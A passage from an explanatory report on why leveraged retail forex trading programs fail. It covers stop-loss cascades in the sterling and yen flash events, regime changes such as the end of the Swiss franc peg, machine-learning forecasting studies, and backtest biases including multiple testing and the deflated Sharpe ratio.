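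The dollar's fall against the yen on 7 March 2002 seems to fit the pattern in the third row. Deutsche Bank saw two waves of stop-loss selling before the final drop, one as the rate fell below 130.50 and another as it fell below 130.

The model measures losses from a moving average, so a slow decline pulls the average down with it and triggers little, while a sudden shock of the same size can start a cascade. Measuring losses this way fits a market in which traders keep replacing old positions with new ones, but it fits a single stop-loss order less well, since the order stays at its level however slowly the price arrives. Bainier and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and don't test it on market data.

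The one direct measurement of the same product comes from cryptocurrencies. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) studies the October 2025 crash on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced closing. The crash was the largest single-day wave of forced closings on record in crypto futures of this type. The product rose from 0.03 the day before to about 0.20 in the first half hour, but stayed far below one. Forced sales grew from $644 million in that half hour to only $733 million over almost 16 hours, an amplification of 1.14.

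A crash can be enormous without feeding itself in the strict sense if a big enough shock hits many leveraged positions when buyers are scarce. The figure is low partly because the exchange's reserve fund, a feature of its design, absorbed over 63% of the forced selling before it reached the order book. The figure also covers only one exchange, while forced sales on others were moving the same price. And it averages over windows of half an hour or more, so the product may have exceeded one for a few seconds undetected.

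### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The best official account of a currency cascade is the BIS report *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), which a group of central banks prepared with data from the Bank of England. The event happened just after midnight in London, when few people trade pounds.

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03–00:07:11 | The pound falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 on the Reuters platform, with £252 million traded and normal spreads |
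| 00:07:13 | The *Financial Times* publishes an article on French demands for tough Brexit talks |
| 00:07:15 | The rate reaches 1.24, spreads widen sharply, and the Chicago futures exchange pauses trading for 10 seconds |
| 00:07:34 | The rate reaches 1.20, with no bids left on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | Lowest trade on Reuters, at 1.1491, almost 9% below the start |
| 00:08–00:09 | The rate is back between 1.20 and 1.22 |
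| about 00:20 | The rate settles about 2.2% below its level before the event |

The fall began ten seconds before the article appeared, although early commentary blamed the article. The BIS assigns a larger role to automatic selling, chiefly by banks hedging options. As with the franc in 2015, the hedges forced banks to sell a falling currency, much as stop-losses would. Many banks also held barrier options, which start or end when the rate touches a set level and can force a bank to trade a large amount at that price. Stop-losses and other client orders played a secondary role.

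The Bank of England asked the 12 most active dealers how much they would have had to sell as the pound fell. The total was about £3.5 billion between the starting level and the low, for the dollar and euro rates together. Only a little over £2 billion changed hands on Reuters and the futures exchange in the ten minutes around the event. The heaviest potential selling coincided with the fall through 1.24, where prices began to skip levels, and it tapered off near the price at which the pound began to recover. This pattern is the strongest evidence for a cascade, but it is based on what dealers would have needed to sell. Some will have held back, and nobody knows how much they sold.

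These figures allow a rough test of the cascade condition. A fall of 106 pips on £252 million is 0.42 pips per million. Selling of £3.5 billion over the 1,109 pips down to the low averages £3.2 million per pip. Multiplying the two gives 1.3, above the threshold of 1. But the £252 million covers only trading on Reuters, which normally handles 5% to 10% of sterling trading. If its share was 10% that night, the true impact was a tenth as large and the product was 0.13. Impact then rose steeply as the bids disappeared, so the pound may have crossed the threshold around 1.24, but the public data can't show whether it did.

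Liquidity was also more fragile at that hour. Rough estimates by Bank of England staff suggest that when the price range within a minute widened by 10 pips, the spread grew by 0.3 pips during the day and by 2 pips between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. Some dealers said they now execute stop-losses with less regard for market conditions, because they read the rules on serving retail customers as leaving them no discretion.

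BIS could not establish who started the selling. A mistyped order, a deliberate push and retail trading in Asia were all possible causes, but there was no hard evidence for any of them. The trade data were anonymous and covered a small part of the market. The dealers' figures left out retail brokers, so the report probably understates the role of private traders' stop-losses and close-outs. Most speculators had been betting on a weaker pound, which is evidence against a mass exit from losing positions as the main force. According to Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash*, a later Bank of England staff paper found a very large number of mostly small trades and described the last stages of the fall as particularly unusual.

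### The yen, 3 January 2019

Private traders were more important in the next case. For years Japanese households had borrowed yen cheaply through currency brokers to hold dollars, Australian dollars, Turkish lira and other currencies with higher interest rates, a strategy known as the carry trade. These positions lose money when the yen rises, and brokers then buy yen to close them.

Brokers normally match their clients' orders against one another and send only the difference to the market, but that difference still made up 46% of spot currency trading in Tokyo in April 2018 (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). These clients like to buy currencies that have just fallen, so they steady the market in small declines, much as take-profit orders do. In a large decline, brokers close everyone's positions in the same direction, which leaves few opposing orders to match.

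On the evening of 2 January, New York time, Apple lowered its revenue forecast and investors grew nervous. The yen rose slowly for about an hour. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019), it then jumped 3% against the US dollar in about 30 seconds, at 7:36 a.m. Tokyo time on 3 January, without any important news. Spreads widened from about 2 pips to between 100 and 300. Half a minute later the Australian dollar began to fall, and within two minutes it had lost 3% against the US dollar and about 7% against the yen. Half of the moves reversed within minutes, and spreads were back to normal within the hour. Estimates of the yen's peak gains depend heavily on the source of the quotes, and Han and Westelius (2019), in *Anatomy of Sudden Yen Appreciations*, put them higher, at 4% against the US dollar and 11% against the Australian dollar.

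The Reserve Bank of Australia lists three probable causes. Brokers' automatic closing of Japanese retail positions may have accelerated as the yen rose. Liquidity was very low because New York had closed, Tokyo had not opened, and Japanese banks were on holiday. Some market-making programs switch themselves off in unusual conditions, and trend-following programs may have bought yen.

The bank's wording is cautious because it had only partial data on what Japanese investors held before the event, and none on how many positions the brokers closed in those minutes. Han and Westelius are more definite that stop-losses set off a reversal of carry trades, but their statistical model measures carry trades using weekly data on US futures positions, which can't show what happened within two minutes.

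The unpaid debts are firmer evidence that brokers closed many accounts at bad prices. Clients still owed Japanese brokers 943 million yen, about $8.6 million (Golovtchenko, 2019, *Japanese Brokers Face $8.6m Loss Due to January Flash Crash*). The 6,389 private clients among them owed an average of about 126,000 yen, or $1,150. At Japan's minimum margin of 4%, a 7% move in the Australian dollar against the yen leaves a client on the losing side owing 3% of the position. The total debt was far below the 3.4 billion yen that clients owed after the franc's jump in 2015.

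Other yen and carry-trade episodes look similar. On 17 March 2011 the yen rose about 4% in 25 minutes while several retail platforms were shut for daily maintenance, so clients could neither add money nor close positions before the automatic orders triggered. BIS also lists an 8% fall in the South African rand in ten minutes on 10 January 2016, to which stop-losses on Asian retail positions probably contributed. All of these happened between 9 p.m. and half past midnight in London. In August 2024 carry trades unwound on a much larger scale, over days.

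### One program among many

A program's owner usually picks a stop level by looking at the chart, and so do thousands of others. In the second row of the example above, a long position with a stop at 1.1995 shares its level with €50 million of other orders. The program's own lot moves the price by 0.03 pips, but its order may fill anywhere down to 1.1979. Slippage therefore depends on where others put their stops, as well as on how sharply the price jumps.

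Moving the stop helps less than it seems to. A stop at 1.2005 sells before the price reaches the cluster, but in Osler's data about 60% of the rates that came within 0.01% of a round number were not beyond it 15 minutes later. A stop just before the round number would therefore close many positions shortly before the rate turned back in their favour. A stop at 1.1970 is not triggered by the 21-pip cascade, but it fills at a worse price in a cascade that keeps going. A smaller position reduces the loss in both cases.

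Most backtests assume that the system's own trades don't move the price. This is close to true for a single lot, and the historical prices already include the cascades caused by other people's orders. But the simulated fill price is wrong if the backtest closes the position at 1.1995 in a minute when the whole cluster of sell orders was executing.

A program that many people run has a second problem, which can't be found in historical prices. Suppose 2,000 customers buy the same expert advisor, and each holds one lot with the same stop. If the price reaches that stop, they will sell €200 million together. At an impact of 0.3 pips per million euros, this would push the price down 60 pips, even if each customer's backtest was correct for a single account.

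## Why forecasts go wrong after a regime change

Stop-losses, margin rules and cascades determine how much a position loses once the rate moves against it, but the program holds that position because of a forecast. Most forecasts come from a model fitted to prices from a past period, and the model stays useful only if the future resembles that period in two ways.

Let x be the model's inputs, such as recent returns, volatility and interest rates, and r the return that follows. The training data are a sample from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

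P(x, r) = P(x) × P(r | x)

P(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(r | x), the link, is the distribution of returns that follows a given combination. Either factor can change without the other. An input shift is a change in P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift, and a link change is a change in P(r | x), which they call concept drift.

### Input shift and link change

A change in volatility is the most common input shift. *EXFormer* (Liu, Ślepaczuk and Tang, 2025) splits daily exchange rates from May 2010 to August 2024 into training data (the first 80%), validation data for tuning (the next 10%) and test data (the last 10%). The table shows the standard deviation of daily returns in each part, and the largest one-day move in two of them.

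| Pair | Training | Validation | Test | Largest move, training | Largest move, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUR/USD | 0.53% | 0.59% | 0.39% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| USD/JPY | 0.55% | 0.71% | 0.58% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| GBP/USD | 0.56% | 0.72% | 0.42% | 9.3% | 1.8% |

If daily moves in EUR/USD follow a normal distribution, a rule that trades after any move of more than 0.5% would act on about 35% of days in the training period and 20% in the test period. The same rule now trades a little over half as often, and only after moves that have become fairly unusual.

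An input shift harms forecasts only because the model fits poorly where it had little data. A model that had learned the correct link for every possible x could handle any mix of inputs, but its forecasts would still go wrong if the link itself changed.

In theory, a currency with a high interest rate should lose about as much in value as it pays in extra interest. In practice, such currencies have often held their value or risen, which is why the carry trade can be profitable. Suppose a model learns from calm years that a currency gains 0.5% a year for each percentage point of extra interest. With a gap of 4 points, it forecasts a gain of 2%. When investors cut their risk, as they did in August 2024, they sell high-interest currencies and the currency falls. The model still forecasts a 2% gain because the interest rate gap hasn't changed.

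The link also changes over decades. Neely and Weller (2013), in *Lessons from the Evolution of Foreign Exchange Trading Strategies*, simulated a trader who chose among currency strategies based on their past results. The simulated trader did not pick carry trades until well into the 1990s.

A shift in a model's inputs can be seen by monitoring them, often within days. But a change in how those inputs relate to the quantity being forecast shows up only in the forecast errors, which for a trading program usually means in its losses.

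### The pegged-currency trap

Many programs set the size of a position from recent volatility, so that an ordinary day costs the same share of the account in any market. With a daily risk budget k and a daily standard deviation σ,

position / equity = k / σ

and a jump of size J against the position costs a share J × k / σ of the account. The table uses a budget of 1% and the franc's jump of 29%.

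| Daily standard deviation | Position / equity | Loss on an ordinary bad day | Loss in a 29% jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1.4 | 1% | 41% |
| 0.3% | 3.3 | 1% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 290% |

The rule sets the largest position when the data are calmest, as they are when a central bank holds its currency steady. Though it looks cautious, it gives a $1,000 account the $10,000 position that left its owner $1,900 in debt.

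The direction of the position probably also came from the data used to fit the model. While the Swiss floor was in place, the euro held or recovered every time it neared 1.20 francs, so any model fitted to those years would have learned to buy near that level. The forecast and the sizing rule therefore added to the same risk.

The floor lasted about 870 trading days. If one day in 870 brings a move of 29%, that day alone contributes 0.29² / 870 to the daily variance, which is a standard deviation of 0.98%. The rate's full daily volatility was therefore close to 1%, ten times that of the calm days. A program that used this figure would have held a position equal to its equity and lost 29%. But nobody could have estimated the figure from the data before 15 January 2015, because the data contained no jump. Someone who had read the history of other currency pegs could have made a rough guess.

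Updating the estimate more often doesn't help. With a 20-day window, measured volatility would have been 0.1% the day before the jump and 6.5% the day after. The program would then have cut its position to 0.15 times equity, but the jump would already have wiped out its equity.

### Models that track regimes

One response is to put the regimes into the model. The economist James Hamilton introduced the standard version, Markov switching, in 1989. The market is always in one of a few hidden states, for example calm (C) or turbulent (T), each with its own mean return and volatility, and it moves between them with fixed probabilities. Let q be the probability, after yesterday's return, that the market is turbulent. Before today's return arrives, that probability is

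π = p(C→T) × (1 − q) + p(T→T) × q

and afterwards it becomes

q′ = π × f_T(r) / [π × f_T(r) + (1 − π) × f_C(r)]

where f_T(r) and f_C(r) are the probability densities of today's return r in the two states. A return that is far more typical of turbulence than of calm raises q. The owner must fix the number of states in advance and estimate their properties from past data, so a kind of market that has never occurred has no state of its own.

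Online change-point detection drops the list of states. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, the time since the last change. After each change the market gets new parameters, which have nothing to do with the old ones. Let H be the chance of a change on any day and f_n(r) the density of today's return, given the data from a run that has so far lasted n days. Each day the algorithm updates two sets of weights:

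weight of run n + 1 = (old weight of run n) × f_n(r) × (1 − H)

weight of run 0 = sum over all n of (old weight of run n) × f_n(r) × H

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Predictions based on long runs are more confident than those based on short runs because they use more data. Surprising returns are more likely under the less confident predictions, so when they arrive, probability moves to the short runs.

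Adams and MacKay tried this on daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from July 1972 to June 1975, a period that included the start of the oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. They let the variance change and set H to 1/250, or one expected change per trading year. The example doesn't measure how quickly the method reacts.

The table covers a simple case with the same settings, in which a currency moves 0.4% a day for 100 days and then starts to move 1.2% a day. It gives the approximate probability that a new run has begun within about the past four weeks.

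| Moves of 1.2% so far | Probability of a recent change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 96% |

The algorithm takes only three days to put the probability of a change above 50%. But a program that sizes positions for daily moves of 0.4% holds positions worth 2.5 times its equity, so three daily moves of 1.2% against it cost about 9% of the account in that time. An owner could act at a probability of 5% instead, but would then cut positions after every isolated 1.2% day in a calm market.

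The lag in detecting a new regime matters much less for a jump. The algorithm would detect the change immediately after a single 29% move, but that same move would also cause the loss.

For a peg, then, only a forecast of the change would help. *Macroeconomic Message Passing for Anticipating Foreign Exchange Regime Changes* (2026) attempts such a forecast for the dollar-yen rate with a network of logical rules. It trains the network on the first 60% of an hourly price history and tests it on the remaining 40%, focusing on long calm periods and the transitions that end them. Such tests are hard to score because regimes last for weeks or months. A forecaster that always predicts no change in the next hour is almost always right, and even a long test period contains few transitions.

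### How much past data to use

The owner of a trading system can respond to regime changes by refitting the model regularly on recent data. Fifty days after a change, however, a 250-day window still draws 80% of its data from the old regime. A window short enough to exclude the old regime contains too little data to fit the model well.

How much data a model needs after a regime change depends on what it has to estimate. For volatility, the relative error is roughly 1/√(2n) with n days of data, so 20 days give the standard deviation to within about 16%. For the average return, the error is σ/√n, where σ is the daily standard deviation. If σ is 0.7%, 20 days give an error of 0.16% a day, while a good strategy without leverage might earn 8.5% a year, or 0.034% a day. Reducing the error to half of that return takes over 1,700 trading days, or about seven years, which is twice as long as the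 Swiss franc floor lasted.

So a program can learn the size of moves within one regime, but hardly their direction.

Finer data do not solve this, because they add more bars without adding more regimes. *Evolving intraday foreign exchange trading strategies utilizing multiple instruments price series* (2014) trains on ten months of 5-minute bars for four dollar pairs, or 87,603 data points. It uses a long sample because strategies fitted to short ones learn particular trends and then barely trade on other data, or perform disastrously. But ten months may still contain only one regime. Avdeenko raised the same objection to neural networks, which need more data than a regime supplies.

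Owners who don't want to discard old data can use an expanding window, which keeps its starting date and grows with time. The dollar-yen study uses one. Its estimates are stable, but they react more slowly to change every year.

### How trading-rule profits decayed

A regime can also end so gradually that no detector flags it. The best record of this in currencies is *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Neely, Weller and Ulrich, 2006), which took trading rules that earlier studies had found profitable and tested them on the years after those studies' data ended. Some of the rules are close to what retail programs still use. A one-percent filter rule, for example, buys a currency once it has risen 1% from a recent low and sells once it has fallen 1% from a recent high. A channel rule buys when the price passes its highest level over a set number of previous days.

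The table shows average annual returns without leverage, after interest and trading costs. Trading costs fall in a straight line from 0.10% per change of position in 1973 to about 0.02% in 2005. All periods in the last column end in June 2005.

| Rules | Original period | Return | Later period and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rules, ten currencies | April 1973–1980 | 5.11% | from 1981: 2.92% |
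| One-percent filter, four currencies | 1976–1990 | 8.47% | from 1991: −1.14% |
| Channel rules, four currencies | 1982–1990 | 5.74% | from 1991: 1.91% |
| Statistical forecasts from past returns (ARIMA), four currencies | 1979–November 1987 | 7.09% | from December 1987: 2.97% |
| Rules evolved by a search program, six pairs | 1981–October 1995 | 2.94% | from October 1995: 0.15% |
| Markov-switching rules, four currencies | early 1980s–1998 | 6.24% | from 1999: 2.87% |

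Every group did worse. At a leverage of 24, as in the $5,000 account with one lot of euros, a return of −1.14% a year becomes a loss of about 27%, before the higher spreads that private traders pay.

The original profits may have been chance, if researchers picked rules that were popular because they happened to have worked. The profits should then vanish exactly where the original data end. A break at that point fits the data best for the filter and moving-average rules first tested on 1976–1990. The other groups of rules give little support for this explanation, and the filter rules in the first row kept earning money for years. A test that searches for the break date puts most breaks in these traditional rules between 1989 and 1993. The breaks for the pound lie near 16 September 1992, when Britain left the European system of managed exchange rates, and those for the yen are in 1999.

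Neely and colleagues conclude that the early profits were real and that competition gradually reduced them. The number of hedge funds grew rapidly in the early 1990s, just as the profits from the simplest rules disappeared. They also argue that complicated rules last longer because fewer people can copy them. The table supports this only in part, since returns from the evolved rules fell almost to zero and the Markov-switching rule for the yen lost 10.5 percentage points a year. Returns are also so noisy that the difference between the periods is not statistically significant for most single currencies. The strongest evidence of a decline is that nearly all the differences are in the same direction.

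An owner would have taken years to notice the decay. Portfolios of the 1976–1990 rules had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.90 in that period and −0.02 afterwards. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio drops from 0.9 to zero, it takes (2/0.9)² years, or nearly five, before its new average return is two standard errors below the old one.

### Learned systems on later data

Early results for trading systems that learn for themselves looked good, but they leave open whether such systems carry over to a new regime. In 2018, Carapuço and colleagues reported that a neural network trained by reinforcement learning made profits in EUR/USD backtests. Saidd points out that their simulator did not explicitly model overnight interest, margin requirements or forced closing, so it could not have shown the losses that matter most in this report.

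*Trading Foreign Currency Using Artificial Neural Network Strategies* (Vanstone and Finnie) uses a small neural network to decide which price breakouts to buy. *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca, 2021) describes a trading agent that keeps learning while it trades. Liu and colleagues forecast the next day's currency return with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (Mertens, 2025) trains agents to choose their exposure to the euro every hour.

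| Study | Data and test period | Costs | Result in the test period | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanstone and Finnie | EUR/USD, hourly; trained on 2000–2005, tested on 2006–April 2011 | Typical transaction costs | $226 per trade on five lots, against $269 in training | Short positions, drawdown |
| Borrageiro and colleagues | Major currency pairs; seven-year test | Execution and overnight funding | Compound return of 9.3% | Trading at other times than the daily close |
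| Liu and colleagues | EUR/USD, USD/JPY and GBP/USD, daily; test of nearly a year, data end in August 2024 | Costs and slippage | 7%, 19% and 9% | A shock as large as those in the training data |
| Mertens | EUR/USD, hourly, 2020–2025; last 30% as test | Spread plus 0.005% commission | No consistent profit | Leverage, slippage, a second test period |

The result of Vanstone and Finnie looks the most robust, because their test period includes the financial crisis of 2008 and the profit per trade barely fell. But the system only buys euros, and the euro rose in both periods, from about $1.00 to $1.18 in the first and from there to about $1.48 in the second. For a buyer, that is much the same regime twice. The average also covers more than five years, so it gives no separate result for the crisis. The profit is 4.5 pips per trade, which a slightly wider spread would consume. (The training target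 was easy to hit too. The network had to recognise cases in which any of the next 12 hourly closes was higher than the current one, and in a random walk that happens 84% of the time.)

If the 9.3% return reported by Borrageiro and colleagues is the total for the seven years, it amounts to about 1.3% a year. That is modest, though the agent had to trade at 5 p.m. New York time, when costs are highest.

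Liu and colleagues report the best results, but they had the easiest test for two of their three currency pairs. In the test data, the standard deviation of the euro and the pound was about a quarter lower than in training, and the largest daily move in any pair was 2.2%. They report that further checks confirm the model's advantage in volatile and falling markets.

Their accuracy figures are harder to believe. The model's average squared error was mostly between 49% and 76% of that of a "random walk" benchmark. If that benchmark forecasts no change, a figure of 50% means that the model explains half of the variance of daily returns, and a program trading on it would have a Sharpe ratio above 10. The reported ratios exceed 1.8, which is excellent but far below 10. The benchmark may instead repeat yesterday's return, since the random-walk strategy in the trading test bets that yesterday's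 direction will continue. Its squared error would then be about twice the variance, so a model that always forecasts zero would score 50%, and most of the reported forecasts would be no better than forecasting no change. The trading profits don't depend on this benchmark, but they come from a single period of less than a year.

Mertens tested 16 network sizes with five random starts each. The widest networks earned the most on the training data but lost that advantage on the test data. None made a profit there, and the best of them had stopped trading and held one position. Mertens's explanation is that an agent has to predict well to cover its trading costs, and by the time it has learned to do so from such noisy data, it is close to memorising the data. The ranking of the designs is uncertain because each had only five random starts and the results varied widely between them.

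Maskiewicz and Sakowski (2025) tested reinforcement learning on daily data from 2019 to 2023 for three currency pairs, the S&P 500 share index and Bitcoin. It produced better risk-adjusted returns than classical supervised learning, partly because the agents stayed out of unfavourable markets. In a thesis on EUR/USD from 2022 to 2024, however, van Oosterhout (2025) found that an agent's performance depended heavily on its inputs. When results depend that much on a design choice, a good result may reflect the choice more than the market.

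Two 2026 studies of the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars are less encouraging. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) refits its models on an expanding window and finds that four methods that combine many decision trees failed to beat a forecast of no change. The rate drifted down from about 1.40 in November 2024 to 1.36 in May 2026, and a simple linear model may have exploited that trend better.

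*Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) reports R² values of 0.84 to 0.92, meaning that its forecasts account for 84% to 92% of the variation in the rate. A no-change forecast, which repeats the last price, did better at every horizon. The price an hour from now is nearly the same as the price now, so repeating it gives a high R². For example, if the rate has a standard deviation of 0.02 over the test period and changes by about 0.001 an hour, the no-change forecast has an R² of 0.9975.

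### Confident forecasts in unfamiliar markets

Many programs, including Avdeenko's, trade only when their model is confident. The model calculates the probability of a rise by assuming that its description of the market is right, so the probability doesn't account for the chance that the description no longer applies.

Outside the training range it can become absurd. Suppose a model has learned from a calm, pegged currency that small moves tend to reverse a little. It divides yesterday's return by the standard deviation in training, 0.1%, to get z, and computes

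P(up) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1 × z))

In training, z lies between −3 and 3, and the probability stays between 43% and 57%. After a fall of 29%, z is −290 and P(up) is within one part in a trillion of 100%. The formula extrapolates a weak pattern from moves of a tenth of a percent to a move a hundred times larger than any in its data. A program that scales its positions by confidence would buy as many euros as the broker allows. The euro did recover part of its fall on 15 January 2015, so the forecast would have been right by luck, but the program would still have had to withstand the swings before the recovery.

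Other models fail less visibly. A decision tree sorts each new case into a group of training cases and returns that group's average, so it would give the same forecast after a fall of 29% as after one of 0.3%. A Markov-switching model divides 100% probability among its existing states, so after such a fall it would give its turbulent state a probability near 100%, even if that state had a daily standard deviation of 1%. In Mertens's tests, networks whose internal signals stay within fixed limits did best on unseen data, and he suggests that the limits keep them from overreacting to outliers. Training on invented crises can further widen the range of conditions a model can handle, but only to the kinds of crisis its developers think to include.

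A program can also check whether today's inputs lie within the training range and not trade if they don't. That would stop it from trading on the 290-sigma forecast. It would not have helped against the reversal of the carry trade, since interest-rate gaps in August 2024 were well within the range of earlier years.

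## Why backtests and simulated training miss these losses

Owners usually test how a program will cope with a jump by running a backtest, which simulates the program on past prices. The simulation must make assumptions about fills, spreads and the broker, and the usual ones are nearly true on a quiet day but badly wrong in a jump. The past prices may not include a jump. Most owners also try many versions of a program and keep the one with the best result, which makes even a worthless program look good.

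### Fills, spreads and the missing broker

Most backtests read price bars instead of individual quotes. When a bar's low is below a long position's stop-loss, the software closes the position at the stop level. That is roughly accurate if the rate passed through the level pip by pip. But for the franc client with the stop at 1.1900, a backtest would show the planned loss of 1,000 francs instead of the 10,000 to 27,500 francs lost at real brokers' average fills.

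Bars also don't record the order of events within them. If a bar covers both the stop and the target, the software has to assume which came first. For example, a program without skill whose target and stop are both 50 pips away wins half its trades. If 20% of its trades end in a bar that covers both levels, and the software always counts these as wins, the win rate in the test rises to 60% and the program seems to earn 10 pips per trade before the spread. Exit levels that raise the win rate also make a program look more skilled than it is.

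Backtests usually assume a constant spread, partly because many price histories contain only bids. Suppose a program pays a spread of 2 pips on 99 trades and 100 pips on the hundredth, which was at the low end of spreads during the yen's jump in January 2019. Its average cost is 2.98 pips, so a profit of 1 pip per trade in a backtest with a constant 2-pip spread falls to 0.02 pips. A program that trades after large moves pays the wide spread more often, and if it does so on five trades in a hundred, its average cost is 6.9 pips. A backtest that uses only bids also misses margin close-outs of short positions caused by a jump in the ask.

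Many simulators also have no margin close-out. A real broker would close out the $5,000 doubling program with the 0.25% margin at a loss of $4,055. A simulator without a margin check lets the program buy another 6.4 lots after a 300-pip fall, when the account is already $1,000 in debt. A 48-pip rebound then turns the whole sequence into a gain of about $96, which the backtest records as a win.

### Prices from the future and crises that are missing

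A test has look-ahead bias if the program uses information that nobody had at the time. In a crude case, a rule buys EUR/USD after a rising hour, but the simulator fills the order at that hour's opening price. The rule then appears to earn about 10 pips per trade even if it has no predictive power, and most owners will suspect an error.

A subtler version matters more for jumps, because a backtest can include the crisis and still understate the loss. Many programs scale their inputs by the average and standard deviation of the whole price history. If position sizes depend on the same figures, a backtest of the franc peg includes the 2015 jump in its volatility estimate and loses 29% of the account. The same program running live would have had data only from the calm days and lost 290%, as in the previous section.

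The choice of what to trade can also leak information into a backtest. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that leaving failed companies out of share data distorts returns by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. A currency backtest has the same problem if it covers only the pairs a broker offers today. At FXCM, for example, that would leave out the pairs it dropped after the franc's jump.

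Often the crisis simply isn't in the data. If jumps of some size come at random, once in ten years on average, a three-year history has a 74% chance of containing none, and even a ten-year history has a 37% chance. Researchers sometimes remove a crisis on purpose. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), a test of trading on the price gap between PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares, calculates its corrected performance figures on a sample without the COVID-19 period. That is defensible for studying normal markets, but it leaves out the weeks in which a leveraged version would have been most likely to fail. (A history from a different regime has the opposite problem, since it contains plenty of data about a market that no longer exists.)

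### The best of many worthless programs

Trying many variants of a strategy distorts a backtest even if the simulator is perfect. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated the size of this distortion in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014).

Suppose an owner tests N variants of a program, and none of them has any skill, so the true Sharpe ratio of each is zero. The Sharpe ratio measured over y years still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√y. The owner keeps the highest of the N. If the variants are independent and their returns follow a normal distribution, its expected value is approximately

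(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Z⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 variants, the bracket is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. With five years of data, the best of 100 worthless variants has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.53 / 2.24 = 1.13.

| Variants tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
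|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 8,960 | 3.83 | 1.71 | 1.21 |

Testing 45 worthless variants of a strategy on five years of data is enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would impress most investors. Five settings for a short moving average, five for a long one and four stop distances make 100 variants.

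Bailey and colleagues also ran such a search. They generated 1,000 days of prices as a random walk, in which no rule can have an edge. They then tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the stop-loss and the direction. The best version bought on the 11th business day of the month, held for four days, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test, which does not account for the other 8,799 versions, gave a less than 1% chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

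The formula gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.9 for 8,800 independent variants over four years. The actual best was 1.27, about what 100 independent variants would give, because neighbouring settings make nearly the same trades. A fine grid search therefore contains fewer independent trials than the raw count implies, but still more than enough to produce a good backtest by chance.

The formula uses a normal distribution, which understates the problem for programs with frequent small gains and rare large losses. In the earlier example, 37% of programs that earn nothing on average got through 290 trades without a jump. If an owner compares ten such programs that hold positions at different times, there is a 99% chance that at least one got through without a jump, and one of those will rank first.

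Choosing a strategy variant because it did well on pure noise makes the backtest misleading but doesn't lead to losses on average. In simulations with random walks, the winning variants had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in the period used to choose them and about zero afterwards. But if gains tend to reverse, the winners lose money on average afterwards, because a variant that profited from an unusually long drift is the most exposed when the rate drifts back.

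### Correcting for the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for both the search and the shape of the returns. It gives the probability that a program's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the one that the best of N worthless variants would be expected to show:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per day, T is the number of days, and Φ is the normal distribution function. SR₀ is the bracketed term from the previous formula times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the variants. The skewness g₃ is negative if large losses outweigh large gains, and the kurtosis g₄ is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for fat tails.

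Suppose the best of 100 variants has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, or 0.095 per day over 1,250 days. If it were the only variant tested, the probability that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero would exceed 99.9%. But SR₀ is 0.072 per day, so the deflated probability is only 79%. If the returns also have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, as those of a program with occasional large losses might, it drops to 76%.

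The second drop is surprisingly small, and it depends on the data including the large losses. If the history contains no jump, the skewness and kurtosis don't reflect one, so the deflated Sharpe ratio helps correct for testing many strategies but offers little protection when the data lacks a crisis.

The rule chosen in the PepsiCo and Coca-Cola study was the best of 901 and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.423, and a value below 0.5 means the rule did worse than the best of 901 worthless rules would be expected to do. In short tests, the Sharpe ratio a strategy has to beat is much higher. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 test days and 545 logged trials, which put the hurdle at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of its strategies came near that.

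All this depends on an accurate N. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which examines trading strategies found by language models, takes N from an automatic log of every variant the search ran instead of from a researcher's memory. An automatic log matters more as searches become automatic, since a model can try thousands of variants overnight. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, offer a related method that reduces the reported Sharpe ratio by a "haircut" based on the number of tests.

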